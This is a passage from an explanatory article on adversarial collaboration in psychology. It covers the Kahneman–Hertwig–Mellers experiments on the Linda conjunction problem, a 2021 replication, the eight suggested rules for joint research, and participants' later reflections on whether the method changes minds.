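| Likely item ("feminists", "artists") | 47.7 | 58.43 | 45.1 | 36.20 |
| Unlikely item ("bank tellers", "Republicans") | 21.4 | 9.87 | 19.8 | 18.38 |
| "and" | 30.4 | 18.80 | 42.7 | 15.19 |
| "and are" | 21.8 | 19.55 | 20.0 | 15.55 |

For Linda, "and" and "and are" both produced clear conjunction effects, each more than five times its standard error, and the means for the two wordings were practically the same. Experiment 2 of the 2001 paper had found an effect only with "and", and that difference was the paper's best evidence for Hertwig's explanation.

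The James problem produced no conjunction effect with either wording. The combined estimates were slightly lower than the estimate for "Republicans", as they should be. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested that James sounds less like an artist than Linda sounds like a feminist. The estimates for "artists" and "Republicans" were 17.8 points apart, compared with 48.6 for "feminists" and "bank tellers", and earlier research had found larger effects when one part is likely and the other very unlikely. This may well explain the 2021 result, but it can't explain the change since 2001, because in Experiment 2 the two gaps were almost equal and "Republicans and artists" produced a larger effect than "bank tellers and feminists".

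Chandrashekar and colleagues took the Linda results as support for Kahneman. The results do support his original prediction that "and are" would produce an effect. But he had explained the effect's absence from Experiment 2 by saying that people who see one item by itself think analytically and notice the restriction. The participants in 2021 also saw one item by itself, yet they showed the effect.

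Kahneman's explanation could still hold if the online participants were hurried or distracted, since he expected distraction to restore the effect. Their other answers show some signs of carelessness. On average, one group estimated that 21% of American women and 10% of American men are bank tellers, but only 9% of Americans overall, which is impossible. Still, inattention is a guess, because nobody varied how much attention people paid.

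The 2021 results are harder to reconcile with Hertwig's explanation. He had argued that the effect returned in Experiment 3 because fillers lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" to 14.3. In 2021 the estimate was even lower, at 9.87, without any fillers. The mean for "and are" was close to its level in Experiment 2, so nearly all of the new effect came from the lower estimate for "bank tellers". The 2021 participants, whose average age was 39, may have known better than Ohio undergraduates how few people work as bank tellers.

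The sample was also large enough to put an upper limit on how many people misread "and" alone. The mean for "and" was 0.75 points below the mean for "and are", with a margin of error of about 4, so the true mean for "and" could be at most about 3.3 points higher. Someone who read "and" as a union should give at least 58.43, the mean for "feminists", which is 39 points above the mean for "and are". If nobody read "and are" as a union, at most about 8% of people read "and" that way, compared with 24% in Berlin.

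But some people may have read both phrases as unions, and Chandrashekar and colleagues did not ask participants how they read them. If one person in five did so and answered 58.43, while the rest answered 9.87, the mean for "bank tellers", the overall mean would be 19.6, almost exactly what the researchers found for "and are". The James results don't rule this out either. If a fifth of the participants had answered 36.20, the rest would have needed to average only about 10 Republican artists, well below the estimate for Republicans.

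Hertwig could not easily use this defence, because he had chosen "and are" so that people would not read it as a union. But neither he nor Chandrashekar and colleagues combined that wording with the diagram, which would show whether the wording prevents that reading.

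## What rules did they propose, and how did Kahneman judge the method?

Alongside the experiments, Mellers and colleagues published eight suggestions for other scholars who want to test a disagreement together. The suggestions mainly aimed to stop either side from reinterpreting a test after seeing the results. Kahneman later concluded that adversarial collaboration rarely changes anyone's mind, but he still thought it far better than the usual exchange of critiques and replies.

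### The eight suggestions

| | Suggestion | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose joint research before writing a critique. Ask a trusted colleague to be arbiter if the two sides differ greatly in theory or laboratory routine. | Hostile exchanges in print |
| 2 | Agree on the first study in detail, name results that would change your mind at least somewhat, and say how you would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter records the predictions. | Quarrels over who predicted what |
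| 3 | If the sides disagree about unpublished data, include an agreed replication in the first study. | Arguments from data that one side doesn't trust |
| 4 | Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more. | Objections that occur to people only after they see a result they dislike |
| 5 | Agree in advance to write one article together, with separate discussions of limited length if serious disagreement remains. | False consensus, or one side dominating the text |
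| 6 | Give the arbiter control of the data and the right to publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. | A loser who blocks publication |
| 7 | Do the experiments and the writing quickly, within agreed deadlines. | The discord that delay tends to breed |
| 8 | Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that major revisions may be impossible. | A fragile agreement that collapses during peer review |

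Each side should record in advance both its predictions and what it would conclude from an unwelcome result. Readers can then see who was wrong, and whether the loser came up with its explanation before or after seeing the result.

It makes sense to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, because people who dislike a result tend to notice flaws in the test that they overlooked when they agreed to it, and some of those flaws are real. If each side can propose one more study, it can test its objections. Hertwig's suspicion of the filler items, for example, led to Experiment 2. The arrangement still favours whoever goes second. Kahneman proposed Experiment 3 after seeing the results of Experiment 2, and Hertwig could reply in words but not with another study.

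Control of the data matters most when a collaboration breaks down. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other, and they should explain in the article what happened. This makes an unwelcome result hard to suppress, but it also gives the arbiter a lot of power, since the arbiter also settles disputes over design and chooses the journal.

### What the three had agreed themselves

The three adapted the list from an earlier protocol of Kahneman's in light of their own project. They described the result as suggestions that "would have made our experience better", so it is not a record of the rules they followed.

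The paper explicitly states one procedural agreement, that Hertwig and Kahneman could each have one more study after Experiment 1. In practice they also followed several of the other suggestions. They designed the experiments jointly, Mellers collected the data, and the two men wrote separate discussions. The paper gives the main predictions but doesn't mention any result that either man had said would change his mind.

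Some of the advice seems to come from things that went wrong. In his 2022 lecture, Kahneman recalled that the project took a long time. He linked the protocol's rules on record keeping to arguments about what each side had predicted, and said, "It turns out that a lot of notetaking is necessary."

The advice about unpublished data also fits this case, because the dispute began with Hertwig's unpublished study in Munich. Experiment 1 nearly repeated that study, but used about 100 participants instead of 1,000 and shortened "active in the feminist movement" to "feminists". The phrase "who are" produced a conjunction effect in Ohio but not in Munich, and these changes made the difference harder to explain.

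### Earlier collaborations of this kind

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman opened their 2001 paper by calling the method new. Edwin Locke, an American psychologist, then told them that it wasn't. In an *Erratum* in November 2001, they credited a 1988 article by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Locke, and apologised for having missed it.

Latham and Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. They designed experiments together, with Locke as the neutral party, and traced much of the conflict to the different instructions they had given participants. Erez had told people their goals curtly, while Latham had also given them reasons. Latham and Erez came much closer to resolving their dispute than Kahneman and Hertwig did.

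Kahneman had also worked this way with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, in *Varieties of Regret* (1998). He had claimed that people are more likely to regret something they did than something they failed to do. By his account, an investor who sells a better stock to buy a worse one feels more regret than one who never bought the better stock. But Gilovich and Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done than what they had done.

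Kahneman replied that such regrets are wistful and almost pleasant. They ran an experiment together and found that the regrets were mostly wistful but could also be intense. By Kahneman's account, everyone had been wrong. He wrote his first protocol after this project, without knowing about the 1988 article.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Remembering Daniel Kahneman*, Gilovich recalled that the joint project grew out of Kahneman's second thoughts about a chapter by Gilovich and Medvec. Kahneman first left Gilovich a phone message calling the chapter brilliant. A week later he called again to say that it was all wrong and that publishing the data would damage Gilovich's career.

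Kahneman and Hertwig needed an arbiter, though Kahneman did not mention one for the regret study. He told Big Think that friends can easily agree on a study and then write up the results "in two voices", but that an arbiter helps when relations are more tense.

### "Angry science"

Kahneman wanted to replace what he called "angry science", in which critics and their targets publish attacks on each other. In *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003), he described controversy as a waste of effort in which hardly anyone admits an error, and wrote that he felt diminished whenever he caught himself scoring points. In the 2022 lecture he added that critics usually caricature a position, refute its weakest argument and declare the whole position destroyed. He had stopped answering hostile papers, which Tversky thought irresponsible.

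The Linda dispute had given Kahneman plenty of experience of this. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recalled that Kahneman invited him to give two talks at Berkeley in the early 1990s and took ten minutes to respond to each. Gigerenzer found him much easier to debate with than Tversky. He was less happy with the article that Kahneman and Tversky published against him in 1996, which he thought had become more aggressive between submission and publication, with encouragement from a partisan reviewer. Kahneman complained in 2022 that Gigerenzer was still criticizing him 37 years after publishing his first critique.

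In 2001 Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers hoped editors would one day require opponents to collaborate before, or instead of, publishing separate attacks. Kahneman repeated the idea in 2003 and thought editors could easily adopt it.

The psychologists Cory Clark and Chris Ferguson debated this proposal in *Adversarial Collaborations*. Clark supports it and runs a project with Philip Tetlock that helps opponents work together. Ferguson likes the method but doubts it can spread far, because many rivals have spent years trying to destroy each other and would not want to spend several more together. In his experience, it works best among people who like each other and are curious about whether they are right.

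Lee Jussim, who hosted the debate, also favours joint research but rejected Kahneman's view that controversy is a waste of effort. He argued that some mistakes need criticism rather than new data. His example was a paper that counted Stalin and Castro as possible conservatives because they tried to hold on to power, a definition that no experiment could show to be bad.

Gigerenzer's objection to comparing separate groups concerned what counts as an error, so Mellers could not have settled it by collecting more estimates.

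### The 15 IQ points

Kahneman's doubts about changing minds went back to the early 1980s, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, were studying a visual effect involving apparent motion. They agreed on most of the findings but not on the role of attention. With a conference talk due in November, Kahneman proposed running experiments to find out who was right.

Kahneman would design a study, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he predicted, and within minutes she would find a convincing reason why it fitted her theory after all. After several rounds she designed a test of his theory, he agreed to it, and the result went against him. He also found a way to explain the result away. They took eight more years to publish the work, and neither changed position.

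Kahneman's joke about 15 IQ points referred to this sudden cleverness, which he did not think was dishonest. People normally reason forwards from a theory to what it implies. When an opponent proposes a good test, the theory being tested can survive the unwelcome result only with some extra assumption, which is hard to think of in advance. It takes less effort to concede for the moment that the test is fair, because the result follows easily from the opponent's theory. Once people know the result, they can work backwards from it to the missing assumption, which is much easier. They then feel that their only mistake was to accept the test.

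This account is a problem for the protocol's second suggestion. People are supposed to work out beforehand how they would interpret results that contradict their theories, and Kahneman thought they were bad at exactly that. The extra study for each side is the more realistic safeguard, because it is based on the assumption that they will fail. The written record still lets readers see how much each theory had to change.

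### Working with Hertwig

Kahneman called the project with Hertwig much harder than the regret study and "sometimes quite unpleasant". Both men badly wanted to win, and they did not entirely trust each other. But they ended with considerable mutual respect, and Kahneman said their relations had been very cordial ever since.

The 2001 paper is more cheerful. It mentions "mishaps" without describing them, and the three wrote that they had learned more, and more enjoyably, than they would have from replies and rejoinders. Hertwig and Mellers don't seem to have published their own recollections, so the account of the tension comes from Kahneman alone, two decades later, though he quoted Mellers as saying that people "do not change minds, just open a little wider".

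Gigerenzer, who watched from the opposing side of the debate, thought that Kahneman's willingness to work with opponents might be his most important legacy. In an essay quoted in *Danny Kahneman remembered by Gerd Gigerenzer* (2026), he also wrote that one can hardly overestimate the emotional strain it caused Kahneman.

Kahneman also admitted in the lecture that he was unreasonably stubborn about methods, preferred to compare separate groups, and did not take results from other designs very seriously. All three joint experiments used his preferred design. Hertwig called such designs "strange animals" in his part of the paper, so he, unlike Kahneman, had to accept a kind of evidence he distrusted.

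### Why Kahneman came to welcome messy results

Kahneman took part in three experimental collaborations: one with Gilovich and Medvec, one with Hertwig, and one with a group of British economists. All three produced messy results, and in each, both sides made predictions that failed. This disappointed him at first, but he came to see it as likely and desirable.

His reason was that even honest theorists use their intuition to pick studies that will probably support them, so a theory can collect years of favourable results without a hard test. An opponent has the opposite incentive and pushes for studies whose results could contradict the theory. If both sides do this, both theories should fail some of the tests. Since neither side is likely to concede anyway, Kahneman thought it might be best for both to be wrong.

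On this view, the method mainly benefits other researchers. Kahneman drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that when a theory is challenged, it can either become more refined or degenerate into a series of excuses. Kahneman thought that everyone else can eventually tell which is happening, though the theorist may not.

The argument is convincing up to a point, and the effect of "who are" in Experiment 1, which surprised both men, is a good example. But some of the messiness in the 2001 results probably came from using small groups and changing several things between experiments, and that isn't evidence of a weakness in either theory.

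A mixed result can also be clear. Kahneman had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data, with Mellers again as the neutral party, and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that both sides had been partly right and partly wrong.

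Kahneman's favourite collaboration, with Gary Klein, involved no new experiments. Klein studies experienced decision-makers such as firefighters and admires their intuition, which Kahneman's work had taught people to distrust. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, Klein remembered that each first tried to persuade the other, and that they made progress only after they gave that up. Their joint article took about six years to write, and Kahneman recalled that colleagues on both sides didn't want them to work together.

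They agreed that experts can develop reliable intuitions if their work is regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with prompt, accurate feedback. Kahneman insisted on the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree", which Klein found somewhat misleading because they had disagreed all the time. They still liked different stories about experts, with Klein drawn to their insights and Kahneman to their mistakes.

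### What other participants reported

Kahneman based his judgment on his own projects, and he had promoted the method for years. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) gathered responses from 29 scholars in 13 projects, including three who had served as arbiters. They also invited Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, but the responses are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of the three replied.

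When Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% of the scholars reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% includes people who thought their opponents had moved, and is not the share who changed their own minds. This makes it hard to compare with Kahneman's experience, though it looks more encouraging.

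No survey respondent said that the results had favoured the opponent. Five thought that their opponents had not changed their views enough, given the evidence. If those five were right, someone on the other side should have seen the results as a defeat, but the losers may not have replied or may not have thought they had lost. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

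This fits what Kahneman said about explaining away results, but it could also mean that clear defeats are rare. The arbiters generally thought that each side was partly right, in different conditions. The economist George Loewenstein was less generous in his own tribute to Kahneman, and judged that most of these collaborations had not changed either side's mind.

The participants were still positive about the experience. Most found it harder than ordinary research, but when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. Most rated the work above their other publications, and none rated it below. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances.

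These answers almost certainly make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, including members of one failed collaboration, but everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. The survey therefore can't show how often collaborations fail, or how unpleasant the failures are. Participants also rated the quality of their own work, and two of the three researchers who ran the survey are prominent advocates of the method.

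Kahneman also predicted in 2022 that rival theorists in five large collaborations on consciousness, funded with $20 million, would go back on their promise to take results against their theories seriously. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published results in *Nature* that contradicted central predictions of both integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how closely a system's parts interact, and global neuronal workspace theory, which ties it to broadcasting information across the brain. Leading proponents of both theories co-authored the paper, which counts against his forecast, but they did not give up their theories.
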